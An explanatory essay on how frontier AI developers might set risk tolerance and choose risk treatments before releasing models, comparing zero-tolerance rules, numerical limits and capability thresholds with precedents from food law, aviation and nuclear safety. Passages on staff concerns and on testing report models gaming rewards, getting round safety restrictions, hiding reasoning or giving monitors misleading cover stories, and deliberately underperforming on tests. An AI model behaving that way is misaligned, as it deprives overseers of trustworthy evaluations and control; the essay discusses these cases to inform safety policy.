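# Risk tolerance and risk treatment in frontier AI release decisions

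## Risk tolerance, risk treatment and the decision to release a model

Risk tolerance is the level of risk that an organisation has decided in advance not to exceed. Risk treatment is what the organisation does about a risk it has assessed, which can be to avoid it, reduce it, share it with someone else, or accept it. Both terms come from general risk management and now matter to companies that build frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. These companies have to decide whether to train such a model, whether to let their own staff use it, and whether to release it.

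Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the danger to public safety could come from a small number of decisions to train or deploy AI systems, and that a company making one of these decisions necessarily accepts some risk. In their example, a company that deploys a system accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor uses the system's instructions to acquire a biological weapon. The company accepts that risk even if it has not quantified it. Koessler and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that companies had clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept.

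At the 2024 AI summit in South Korea, 16 companies made the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Koessler and colleagues report that the companies committed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would "be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company may define its thresholds by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model, so it can keep this commitment without stating a probability of harm.

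### The vocabulary

The standards define "risk" in two ways. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be positive or negative. The definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which is about safety, covers only the probability and severity of harm to people. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and gives Guide 51 priority for frontier AI, because protecting human life is the main objective there. *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), combines elements of both definitions. It defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, which can be positive or negative.

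The safety definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, is more useful for a release decision. Benefits matter later, when someone decides how much risk is worth accepting. If the risk measurement includes benefits, a dangerous model with a large market can appear low-risk.

The terms "appetite" and "tolerance" come largely from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO). Risk appetite is the amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an organisation is willing to accept in pursuit of value. *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) distinguishes it from risk capacity, the amount of risk the organisation is able to support. COSO defines risk tolerance more narrowly, as the acceptable variation in performance relative to an objective. For example, a courier that aims to deliver 95% of parcels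 on time might tolerate 92%. NIST uses a different definition, adapted from ISO's vocabulary guide, in which risk tolerance is an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives.

People in the AI debate usually want "risk tolerance" to mean a limit on harm, which neither definition quite provides. Koessler and colleagues treat the term as one of several names for a limit on acceptable estimated risk, which they call a risk threshold. Risk thresholds are usually numerical. In US aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI companies have mostly written capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do and require safeguards or a halt when a model reaches them.

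The four treatments are also COSO's. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2004) names them as avoidance, reduction, sharing and acceptance. For an AI company they would look roughly like this:

- **Avoid:** do not train the model, or do not release it.
- **Reduce:** add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests or checks on who gets an account.
- **Share:** pass part of the loss to someone else, through insurance or a contract.
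- **Accept:** go ahead, knowing what risk is left.

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that sets out desired outcomes, lists nearly the same treatments: mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk. A treatment ordering is a rule about which treatment a company must try or rule out before it may use the next. Such a rule adds to the existing vocabulary, since COSO lists the four treatments in two different orders within a few pages and doesn't rank them in either place.

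Inherent risk is the level of risk before treatment, and residual risk is what remains afterward. Accepting a risk counts as treating it, even though acceptance doesn't reduce the risk. Sharing, or transferring, a risk shifts the financial loss to another party but leaves the danger to the public unchanged. A company can therefore treat every risk on its register and still be left with most of the inherent risk. For this reason, Ziosi and colleagues use "mitigation" instead of "treatment", because mitigation excludes transfer and acceptance.

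### Risk to the company and risk to the public

Corporate risk management deals primarily with threats to the company. COSO defines it as a process that identifies events "that may affect the entity" and gives reasonable assurance that the entity will achieve its objectives. COSO's revised framework, *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017), ties risk appetite more closely to strategy, but the organisation still defines that appetite in the context of creating, preserving and realising value.

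Rittenberg and Martens give an example of this working well. A defence contractor that made trucks staked the company on one new vehicle because it thought falling behind in technology was so dangerous. Without a new government order, it would have gone out of business. The board approved the gamble after a long debate, and the company told investors about it. Its shares fell to historic lows. On this account, the decision was sound even though the appetite for risk was very high, because the people who stood to lose had been told the risk and could sell.

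The justification given for the truck mostly fails for a frontier model. If the model helps someone carry out a biological attack, the people who die are not shareholders. Nobody asked them to accept the risk, and they had no shares to sell to avoid it. The company's losses also stop at bankruptcy, while the public's can keep growing, so what the company can survive is a poor guide to the risk it may impose on others. The two kinds of risk do overlap, because a developer whose model contributed to a disaster would face lawsuits and regulators, but a board that looked only at the company's exposure would underestimate the harm in the worst cases.

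NIST considers harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet, and notes that residual risk falls directly on users and affected communities. It still leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance. Koessler and colleagues exclude business risk and conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate actors to set the limits.

### What NIST asks of a developer

NIST does not prescribe a risk tolerance but tells organisations to follow existing risk criteria from law, their sector or their profession, and to "define reasonable risk tolerance" where no such guidelines exist. What counts as reasonable depends on the application and will probably change over time. NIST also concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be easy to use in some contexts while the difficulties of specifying tolerances for AI remain unresolved.

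Two passages in the same chapter support different conclusions about zero tolerance. In the first, NIST warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", because some incidents and failures will happen anyway and unrealistic expectations waste scarce resources. In the second, it says that development and deployment should stop when an AI system presents unacceptable levels of risk, such as when significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". The halt should last until the organisation can sufficiently manage the risks.

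The warning concerns risk in general, including ordinary malfunctions, so someone who wants zero tolerance for one named catastrophe and normal limits for everything else can agree with it. The passage on stopping is harder to apply. Anyone can see that a severe harm is occurring, but a catastrophic risk is arguably "present" to some small degree in any very capable model. On that reading, NIST would have developers halt nearly all frontier work. The phrase about managing risks sufficiently makes the passage much less strict, but it leaves the developer to judge whether that standard is met.

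All of this is voluntary. NIST is also revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), partly because the White House told it in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. NIST does not mention risk tolerance when describing that instruction.

### The decisions a tolerance could govern

A developer makes at least five decisions that people speak of as one "release decision", and they differ in how much the developer can reverse. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. "Internal deployment" is use of the model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release.

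| Decision | Who can use the model | What the developer can take back | What it cannot take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | The training team | It can stop the run and delete the weights | Money, computing time, and what staff have learned about building such a model |
| Internal deployment | Staff and internal systems | It can switch the model off | Code the model has written and actions it has taken |
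| Access for selected users | Chosen customers or testers | It can close their accounts | Whatever those users have made or learned |
| General release | Anyone who signs up | It can restrict or withdraw the service, at a growing cost as customers come to depend on it | The same, across far more users |
| Publication of weights | Anyone with a copy, including people who strip out the safeguards | Very little: it can stop hosting the files | The copies |

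Publishing the weights is the one release decision that a developer cannot usefully reverse. Before publication, the developer holds the weights and can have the working means that NIST asks for to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. Even then, the developer can only stop future use. Closing an account does nothing about a pathogen that the account holder has already made. The early stages are also reversible only if the developer keeps the weights secure, because a thief who copies them during internal deployment has in effect published them.

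Timing also matters because measurements taken early in a system's life can differ from later ones, as NIST points out, and some risks are latent at first and grow as the system changes. Before a training run, the developer has to estimate the risk of a model that does not exist yet. But if it applies its risk tolerance only at general release, it is too late to prevent harm during internal use. A sensible policy would probably check risk at every stage and require the strongest evidence before the developer publishes weights, because later findings could not undo that release.

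### One imagined model in five steps

Suppose a company's board sets a risk tolerance before any testing, under which no model may add more than 1 in 100,000 per year to the chance of a biological attack that kills at least a thousand people. The board also requires staff to consider four ways of treating a risk in this order: avoiding it, reducing it, sharing it and accepting it. The company has trained a new model and wants to put it on general release. The figures in this example are invented, but most of its parts correspond to outcomes in NIST's framework, although NIST does not present those outcomes as a checklist or a fixed sequence.

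1. **Assess the risk.** Testers find that the model gives substantial help with the hard stages of making a pathogen. They estimate that general release without safeguards would add 1 in 5,000 per year to the chance of such an attack. This is the inherent risk.
2. **Compare it with the tolerance.** The estimate is twenty times the limit. The company cannot release the model as it stands, and the ordering comes into play.
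3. **Avoid, then reduce.** Staff first ask whether to shelve the model. The research division argues that it would speed up vaccine work, and reviewers record why they find this persuasive (how good the reason has to be depends on how strictly the order binds). Engineers then add filters and monitoring.
4. **Estimate the residual risk.** With the safeguards on, the figure for general release falls to 1 in 80,000, which is still over the limit. The team goes back to reduction and proposes access for vetted laboratories only. The estimate is now 1 in 400,000, a quarter of what the board allows.
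5. **Share, accept and sign.** The company buys insurance, which changes who pays and leaves the estimate at 1 in 400,000. A named executive then accepts the remaining risk in writing, approves access for the laboratories and refuses general release. The file holds a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for this stated use. It also lists the findings that would make the company withdraw access.

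The policy changed the outcome from the general release the company wanted to a restricted one. But this result depends heavily on the testers' estimate. Developers keep a safety margin between their estimate and their limit to allow for error. Here the estimate is 1 in 400,000 and the limit is 1 in 100,000, so the margin covers an error of a factor of four. If the testers underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, the true risk is 1 in 40,000 and the executive has approved a level of risk the board had forbidden. An error of that size is quite possible, since Koessler and colleagues call estimates of AI risk "still highly unreliable".

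### Three positions

Supporters of zero tolerance think a company should not release a model that carries any level of a named catastrophic risk, whatever the benefits. Supporters of a numerical limit want the company to set a maximum likelihood for each severity of harm in advance, and to proceed only if the residual risk, with a margin for error, is below it. Supporters of capability thresholds with judgement want the company to specify which abilities trigger safeguards or a halt, and to have accountable people make the final assessment of evidence, risks and benefits in each case.

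## The case for zero tolerance of catastrophic risk

Supporters of zero tolerance tend to state it in absolute terms. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, write in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that they see no benefit that could justify abandoning reasonable efforts to avoid them. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer set an even higher bar for artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They argue that a developer that deals with almost every catastrophic threat has still failed, because it has to "prevent any errors of this kind, globally and indefinitely". Their essay appeared in April 2025 in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but they speak only for themselves.

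The strongest version of the position is that some harms are so large and irreversible that nobody may risk them on other people's behalf, least of all a company that profits if the gamble succeeds.

### Three readings of "zero"

A board that adopts zero tolerance still has to decide what must be zero. In the earlier hypothetical, the company's testers estimate that giving vetted laboratories access to its model would add 1 in 400,000 to the annual chance of a mass-casualty biological attack.

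If the board accepts no probability of catastrophic harm, it would refuse to release the model even at a risk of 1 in 400 million. Probably no very capable model could pass such a test.

If the board accepts *no occurrence*, the laboratories get access, and the company shuts the model down if an attack happens. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, took a similar position when he said "we have to shut the labs down" if models prove unsafe, though he called the present fears a distraction (Tom's Hardware, *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, 2026). This reading is nearly useless for the worst harms, because the shutdown comes after the deaths. It makes more sense for warning events. For example, a company could decide to halt training after any escape from a test environment.

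If the board accepts *no breach* of its own rules, it allows no release without the safeguards those rules require. Access goes ahead if the filters, vetting and monitoring all work as specified. If one is missing on launch day, the company waits, however low it estimates the probability of an attack to be. An auditor can check compliance with this version of zero tolerance without knowing that probability, but how well it protects the public depends on how well the rules were written.

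### Why not accept a small risk?

Most industries became safer by learning from their accidents. Collman and colleagues note that people drove mass-produced cars for more than fifty years before anyone invented the three-point seat belt. Many people died in those years, but society could absorb the losses and learn from them, which would be impossible after human extinction.

Small risks also accumulate. If each new frontier model carried an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of an irreversible catastrophe, a hundred models would carry a combined chance of about 9.5%. This is a good reason to worry about limits that look strict for one release but don't account for later ones. However, the arithmetic is also consistent with a very low limit above zero. At 1 in 10 million per model, the combined chance for the same hundred models is about 1 in 100,000.

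The argument from consent is that the public, unlike shareholders, never agreed to bear the risk. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic warned prospective investors of "existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) concludes that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough", noting that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of their own products. But this supports outside control more than it supports zero tolerance, because a legislature could consent to a small risk on the public's behalf, as legislatures do with aircraft and nuclear power.

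Bankruptcy caps a developer's losses, but the developer keeps the revenue from a release that goes well. Collman and colleagues think this distorts the risk assessment. They expect that an honest estimate of total risk would frighten investors and lead politicians to ask whether the companies should exist, so the companies are under heavy pressure not to produce one. They admit they can only guess how much of any particular gap comes from honest mistakes and how much from motivated reasoning.

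The same pressure would act on a numerical limit. In the imagined company, the estimated risk of general release with safeguards was 1 in 80,000, above the limit of 1 in 100,000. If an analyst found grounds to cut that estimate by a fifth, the decision would change from refusal to release, and estimates this uncertain nearly always rest on an assumption that someone can revise. Raman and colleagues describe a similar drift in "marginal risk", the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If each developer compares its new model with the latest ones on the market, every release raises the baseline for the next, and the total risk can grow without any single step looking large.

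A zero rule removes the haggling over how much risk is acceptable. People can still haggle over whether a model falls under the rule.

### Gaps in the developers' own rules

Collman and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated from December 2023 to March 2025. They found that no framework stated how much residual risk the company would accept or described a process for producing probabilities.

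Collman and colleagues' main technical complaint is that the frameworks treated a passed test as an upper limit on what a model could do. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because users may later draw out more with better prompts, tools or further training, and a capable model might deliberately underperform. The frameworks also concentrated on dangers that staff had already thought of. Anthropic, for example, left highly persuasive models out of its commitments, arguing that nobody understood the ability well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that a lack of understanding can't replace an estimate that the risk is below some figure.

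Several of the frameworks contained something like a no-breach rule, but with exceptions. OpenAI would deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower after safeguards, but it could keep developing models rated "high", a level that included helping someone with basic training create a biological or chemical threat. It still permitted "safety-enhancing" development at the next level, "critical". Google DeepMind wrote that its response to inadequate safeguards "may" involve putting a model on hold. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not meet its required safeguards, but it had dropped an earlier promise to plan its finances for a pause. These are fair criticisms of the texts as they stood, and they suggest that a no-breach policy is not easy to write.

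Collman and colleagues want each company to publish its estimate of total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the residual risk it would accept, or else to stop. They would accept even a rough figure for unforeseen dangers, since a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance. They also say a framework should halt any approach whose estimated risk exceeds its expected benefits.

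A supporter of numerical limits could agree with most of that argument. Collman and colleagues seem to reach zero tolerance because they think honest risk estimates would be very high, and they consider disaster the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with current understanding. Someone with a much lower estimate could accept their method and reject their conclusion. Their stricter demand, that nobody ever makes an error of this kind, applies to superintelligence, where they think a single failure could leave no chance to try again.

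### Staff calls to stop training

By late 2026, some insiders said that companies should stop training new models entirely, which goes further than refusing to release them. Mills (2026) reported this in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. She also reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their unreleased models, though some insiders thought the problems could be fixed.

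Part of the worry comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model earns rewards for passing tests. More capable models get better at gaming the rewards, sometimes by getting round safety restrictions. Sources also told Mills that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If a model can mislead its testers, a reassuring test result is weak evidence that it is safe to release, and so is any low risk estimate based on that result.

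The call to stop training follows fairly naturally from that. Refusing to release a model protects nobody if it is already dangerous inside the company. Anthropic's spokesperson made much the same point to Mills, saying that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". The company drew a milder conclusion, saying that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed training a recent model while it improved security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

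Mills's reporting is good evidence that informed people hold the strictest view, since some of her sources have direct knowledge of models that no outside critic has seen. It is poor evidence of how common that view is. The sources are anonymous, so an outsider can't count how many want training to stop, and people who talk to a reporter about safety are probably more worried than their colleagues. Her reporting also includes the argument about incentives, made by people who work under those incentives. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and researchers feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

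### The Delaney Clause

The United States has had a zero-tolerance rule for one kind of harm since 1958. Under the Delaney Clause of its food law, no food additive counts as safe at any dose if it causes cancer in people or animals that eat it, or if appropriate tests show that it causes cancer in either. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted the clause's history in *Les v. Reilly* (1992). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed small quantities of Aramite, a pesticide known to cause cancer, in food. Congressman James Delaney said this had opened a door that "should be slammed shut and locked". Scientists told Congress that it should prohibit all carcinogens because no existing technique could establish a safe level for one.

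Under the clause, officials could decide whether a test was appropriate and what it showed. Once they found that an additive caused cancer, they had no choice and could not weigh its benefits.

The rule then became stricter without any change in its wording. Toxicologists found more carcinogens, and chemists learned to detect far smaller traces. Michigan State University's Center for Research on Ingredient Safety says the lawmakers of 1958 almost certainly did not imagine that researchers would easily detect one part per trillion. The effect is clearest in a related exception for drugs given to livestock, which applied only if "no residue" remained in the meat. US government lawyers advised in a *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995) that the FDA could not declare "no residue" once a method had detected some, even if the amount was too small to pose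 a significant risk. A more sensitive test could therefore make a lawful product unlawful, although the food was no more dangerous than before.

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulated pesticides in food, tried to soften the rule by allowing carcinogenic residues in processed food where the risk was negligible. The Los Angeles Times (1993) explained this as no more than a one in a million chance of cancer from 70 years of exposure. If all of the roughly 250 million Americans at the time had faced that maximum risk, about 250 would have developed cancer as a result over those 70 years. The Ninth Circuit struck the policy down, holding that Congress had meant to ban carcinogenic additives whatever the degree of risk and that only Congress could change this.

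The Supreme Court left the ruling in place in 1993. EPA officials said that at least 32 pesticides might now be banned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*. Supporters of zero tolerance can count this as a success, because the absolute rule survived for more than thirty years, even when the regulator wanted to replace it with a numerical limit.

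It also produced some odd results. The clause covered a pesticide residue in processed food only if processing had concentrated it above the level permitted in the raw crop. The environmental writer Donella Meadows gave the example of a carcinogenic pesticide that was legal at 7 parts per million in an apple but illegal at 8 in apple sauce. The EPA relied on the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987) to argue that this test had little to do with the actual risk of cancer, so the law could ban one pesticide and permit a more dangerous one. William Reilly, then head of the EPA, warned that farmers might replace low-risk pesticides with more harmful ones.

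The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 moved all pesticide residues, in both raw and processed food, to a standard of "reasonable certainty of no harm". The act also allowed slightly higher residues where using the pesticide avoided a greater health risk or a serious disruption of the food supply.

The Delaney Clause still applies to other food additives. *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (Turner, 1998) corrected the many press reports that said Congress had repealed it. The new standard did not end the argument about zero risk. According to Resources' *Resolving the Delaney Paradox*, the Act revived an old dispute over whether a "threshold" for a toxic substance separates some risk from none, or a noticeable risk from an insignificant one.

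The precedent has limits. The EPA was dealing with small risks spread over many people, and farmers often had another pesticide to use. A single attack that killed millions would be a different kind of loss and would make a stronger case for an absolute rule. But the rule would have the same problem with detection. If a developer had to shelve any model that gave measurable help with a weapon, it would have to shelve more models each year as its tests improved, which would give it a good reason not to improve them.

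### Setting the line above "detectable"

Raman and colleagues say that the threshold for intolerable risk should not be so low that it covers "anything detectable by any means available", because that would penalize developers who measure carefully. They set it at a "substantial" increase in risk, meaning one that is more than detectable but less than severe. A small increase should lead to more testing and more work on safeguards.

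A model crosses their proposed threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful than existing sources, such as the internet and the scientific literature, for planning or carrying out an attack. They also propose thresholds for a model that can copy itself and for one that can substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. If a test result's uncertainty range overlaps the threshold, they want a larger study. Some of their thresholds would ignore safeguards, since users have repeatedly bypassed them. For models with published weights, they suggest a threshold as low as halfway to the ability of a human expert.

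The proposal's zero tolerance therefore applies to the outcome, while its working rule is a threshold with a safety margin. In practice this is closest to the no-breach reading, though crossing some of the thresholds would bring tighter risk management instead of an immediate halt. The eight categories include toxic content, discrimination and job losses as well as weapons, and it is hard to see how a company could have zero tolerance for all of these and still release a general-purpose model. Zero tolerance is easier to defend for a short list of harms that society could not recover from.

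### The benefits given up

One objection to zero tolerance is that a refused model might have sped up vaccine research or found dangerous software flaws, and that people die waiting for these advances. Raman and colleagues answer that no benefit can justify a risk above the intolerable level. Below that level, they want regulators to give guidance on weighing substantial risks against substantial benefits. Collman and colleagues are willing to count the benefits, but they suspect that an honest accounting would show an unacceptable risk with or without them.

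Neither reply fully addresses a model that reduces the risk the policy is meant to prevent. A developer might argue that its model would strengthen defences against pandemics, or that its research makes other developers' AI safer. Collman and colleagues say that Anthropic has never published the analysis needed to support the second claim, which would compare the risk it creates with the risk it removes. It is reasonable to demand that analysis, but a board that accepted it would be comparing two probabilities of catastrophe and choosing the smaller, much as Congress did in 1996 when it allowed more of a pesticide to avoid a greater danger to health. The board could no longer claim to accept no probability of the harm, even if it still refused every release that lacked the required safeguards.

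## The case for a numerical limit on risk

A board that compares probabilities of catastrophe must eventually decide what probability is acceptable. Supporters of a numerical limit want the board to set that figure before anyone tests the model, and to delay release until safeguards bring the estimated risk below it.

Much of the appeal is that regulators of other dangerous technologies already work this way.

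### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

US aviation limits catastrophic failures to one per billion flight-hours. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one such failure in about 114,000 years of flying by a single aircraft. A fleet with 10,000 aircraft in the air at every moment would log a billion hours in a little over eleven years.

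The unit of a risk limit matters as much as the number. If each conversation with a chatbot carried a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster, a billion conversations a day would produce about one disaster a day. Limits for AI usually refer to a year for this reason. But Koessler and colleagues point out that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a limit that counts only harm within twelve months of a release could miss the harm from such a weapon.

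The UK nuclear industry uses two limits for the risk of death to a member of the public from one plant in one year. A risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in 1,000,000 is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that goes back to a British workplace safety law of 1974. The operator has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. For example, a plant with a risk of 1 in 50,000 may run, but its operator must install a cheap valve that would halve the risk.

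A single limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once its estimate is just inside the limit. Requiring risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) fixes this weakness. Under an ALARP rule, an AI developer would have to add an inexpensive filter even if its model already met the limit without one. Critics call ALARP vague, and some say it makes companies too cautious and stifles innovation.

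None of this determines where an AI company should set its limit. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied their limits from other industries or countries. For the risk to one individual, many use the same limit of one in a million a year. Their limits differ much more for accidents that kill many people at once. The acceptable likelihood of an event with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion. The first figure comes from a British body dealing with the transport of dangerous substances, the second from a Swiss one dealing with fixed installations and tunnels. An AI company's board that wanted to adopt an existing limit could therefore choose between figures that differ by a factor of 100,000.

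Cost-benefit analysis is the main alternative to copying a limit from another industry, but few regulators have tried it systematically. Maritime regulators did so by adopting aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths as their target for shipping, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may not reflect the value of a fundamental scientific advance. Using revenue would also let a company justify a more dangerous model by showing that the model earned more money.

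### From a tolerance to a rule for release

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, describe how a developer could use a stated risk tolerance to make a decision about a particular model.

The first step is to set a risk tolerance, which the proposal defines as the total risk from AI systems that society is willing to accept, ideally expressed as a probability and an amount of harm per unit of time. If nobody can quantify the harm, the developer can describe it in words and give a number only for its likelihood, for example a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That figure only illustrates the format, and it would be a very loose limit by the standards of a nuclear regulator.

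The developer then builds a risk model, which sets out step by step how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. In a cyberattack, one step might be finding a flaw in some software, and a later one might be running malicious code on a company's network. Nuclear engineers use event trees, which start with something going wrong and follow the possible consequences, and fault trees, which start with the disaster and work back to its causes. The developer estimates a probability for each step and concentrates on the routes that look most severe and most likely. It also pays testers to look for unlisted dangers, because a risk model includes only the routes to harm that its builders thought of.

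Nobody can observe the probability of an attack directly, so the developer next picks two indicators it can measure. A *key risk indicator* is a proxy for the danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A *key control indicator* is a proxy for the protection, such as the number of conversations each month in which users bypass the safeguards. The developer pairs the indicators so that a given level of danger requires a given level of protection. In a hypothetical example from Campos and colleagues, if a model completes 60% of the hacking tasks in Cybench, the developer must reach a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1%.

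Fixing any two of tolerance, danger and protection determines the third. In principle, a developer could answer a more capable model with better protection, but Campos and colleagues say few safeguards exist against the most consequential risks, so developers often have to take their level of protection as given. They can then stay within a fixed tolerance only by limiting how capable the model becomes. A numerical limit taken seriously would therefore restrict what companies train as well as what they release.

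If the developer can't reach the required protection, Campos and colleagues want it to pause development. This could happen fairly soon for very capable models. Past some level of ability, a model is plainly able to do harm, so tests can no longer show that it is harmless, and the developer needs positive evidence that it won't do harm. As of early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no process that gave strong guarantees of this for large language models.

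A company can do most of the preparation before the final training run, including setting its risk tolerance, building the risk model and choosing the paired indicators. This leaves less to argue about when a launch date is close. The company then has to repeat the measurements during training and after release, with testers who try as hard as a real attacker would and outsiders who check the methods.

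Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget. A developer that wants its model to be very good at coding might allocate most of its permitted risk to cyberattacks and leave less for everything else. They admit that linking a test score to a quantity of risk is still difficult, and the whole method depends on that link. A company can measure a Cybench score within days, but the claim that a score of 60% corresponds to a 1% chance of a $500 million loss rests on expert judgement.

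### A worked example

A calculation with invented figures shows what a limit would require. Suppose that groups around the world make 20 attempts a year at some kind of attack, and that each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without the model. With the model's help, the chance rises to 3 in 10,000. The developer's safeguards block 95% of the assistance, so attackers get the model's full help in 5% of attempts and none in the rest.

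With no safeguards, the model would add 2 in 10,000 to the chance of success of each attempt, or 40 in 10,000 a year across all 20. With the safeguards, one-twentieth of that remains:

20 attempts × 2/10,000 added chance × 0.05 unblocked = 2/10,000 a year

(Strictly speaking, this is the expected number of extra successful attacks. At such low values it is almost the same as the chance of at least one.)

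If the board limits added risk to 1 in 10,000 a year, the company can't release the model until its safeguards block at least 97.5% of the assistance.

Now suppose the analysts misjudged the attackers, and an attempt without the model succeeds 1 time in 1,000. The model still triples the chance of success, but tripling a larger number adds more risk, so the safeguards have to block 99.75%. Although the model and its filters are the same, the developer has to cut what gets through to a tenth of the earlier allowance because the estimate of the attackers' competence changed.

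Other assumptions matter too. Each row of the table changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change to the example | Added risk a year with 95% blocked | Blocking needed to meet 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 in 10,000 | 97.5% |
| 40 attempts a year instead of 20 | 4 in 10,000 | 98.75% |
| The model multiplies success by five instead of three | 4 in 10,000 | 98.75% |
| Baseline success is 1 in 1,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 99.75% |
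| The release prompts ten extra attempts a year | 13 in 10,000 | No level is enough |

The last row shows a different kind of risk, one the developer can't filter out. If news of a powerful model encourages ten more groups to try, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding even if the model refuses to help, that alone adds 10 in 10,000 a year.

The 95% figure also overstates the share of attackers the filter stops, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked request and try again. If each try has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tries ten times will succeed about 40% of the time. The added risk is then about 16 in 10,000 a year, eight times the original estimate. A company that reported only its filter's success rate per request would therefore make its risk look much lower than it was.

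It would be fair to distrust the final number for these reasons, but a board can still use the calculation to work out what to ask its staff. A director who knows nothing about biology can ask where the baseline came from and whether "95%" refers to requests or to people.

### Adding up the models

The worked example covers one model, but the public is exposed to the combined risk from every model in use. If 50 models are in use, each at a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, and their risks add up, the combined risk is about 1 in 200 a year. Over ten years that comes to almost 5%, even though every developer has kept to its limit. To hold the total at 1 in 10,000 a year, each model could add only 1 in 500,000, and the developer in the example would have to block 99.95% of the assistance.

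Adding up the models' risks can overstate the total. If all 50 models served the same 20 groups of attackers, the combined risk could never exceed 1 in 250 a year, which is what a single model would add without safeguards. However, suppose each developer blocks 97.5% of the assistance, as its limit requires, and a group tries every model in turn. If the safeguards fail independently, the group will get help from at least one model about 72% of the time. The combined risk is then around 1 in 350 a year, which is less than a third lower than it would be without any safeguards.

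Regulators in other fields decide which risks a limit covers. The US aerospace industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later switched to a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three, which is nearly the same total. Koessler and colleagues conclude that, in general, the fewer scenarios a limit covers, the stricter it has to be.

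An AI company can give its own products a shared risk budget, but it can't set one for its rivals' products. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a developer counts its competitors' expected models as part of the existing risk, its own model appears to add little, and each company may then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. This is probably the best argument for having a regulator set the limit. Campos and colleagues also want regulators to set it, because they think the tolerance should come out of a democratically legitimate process.

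### What the estimates look like so far

Researchers have started to replace invented figures with expert estimates, mostly for cyberattacks. For *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), eleven specialists estimated how much a language model would help a cybercrime group develop and deploy malware, given the difficulty of the hacking puzzles it could solve. They thought the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, might raise the likelihood of success by 5–10%. A model that could solve the hardest puzzles could help significantly more.

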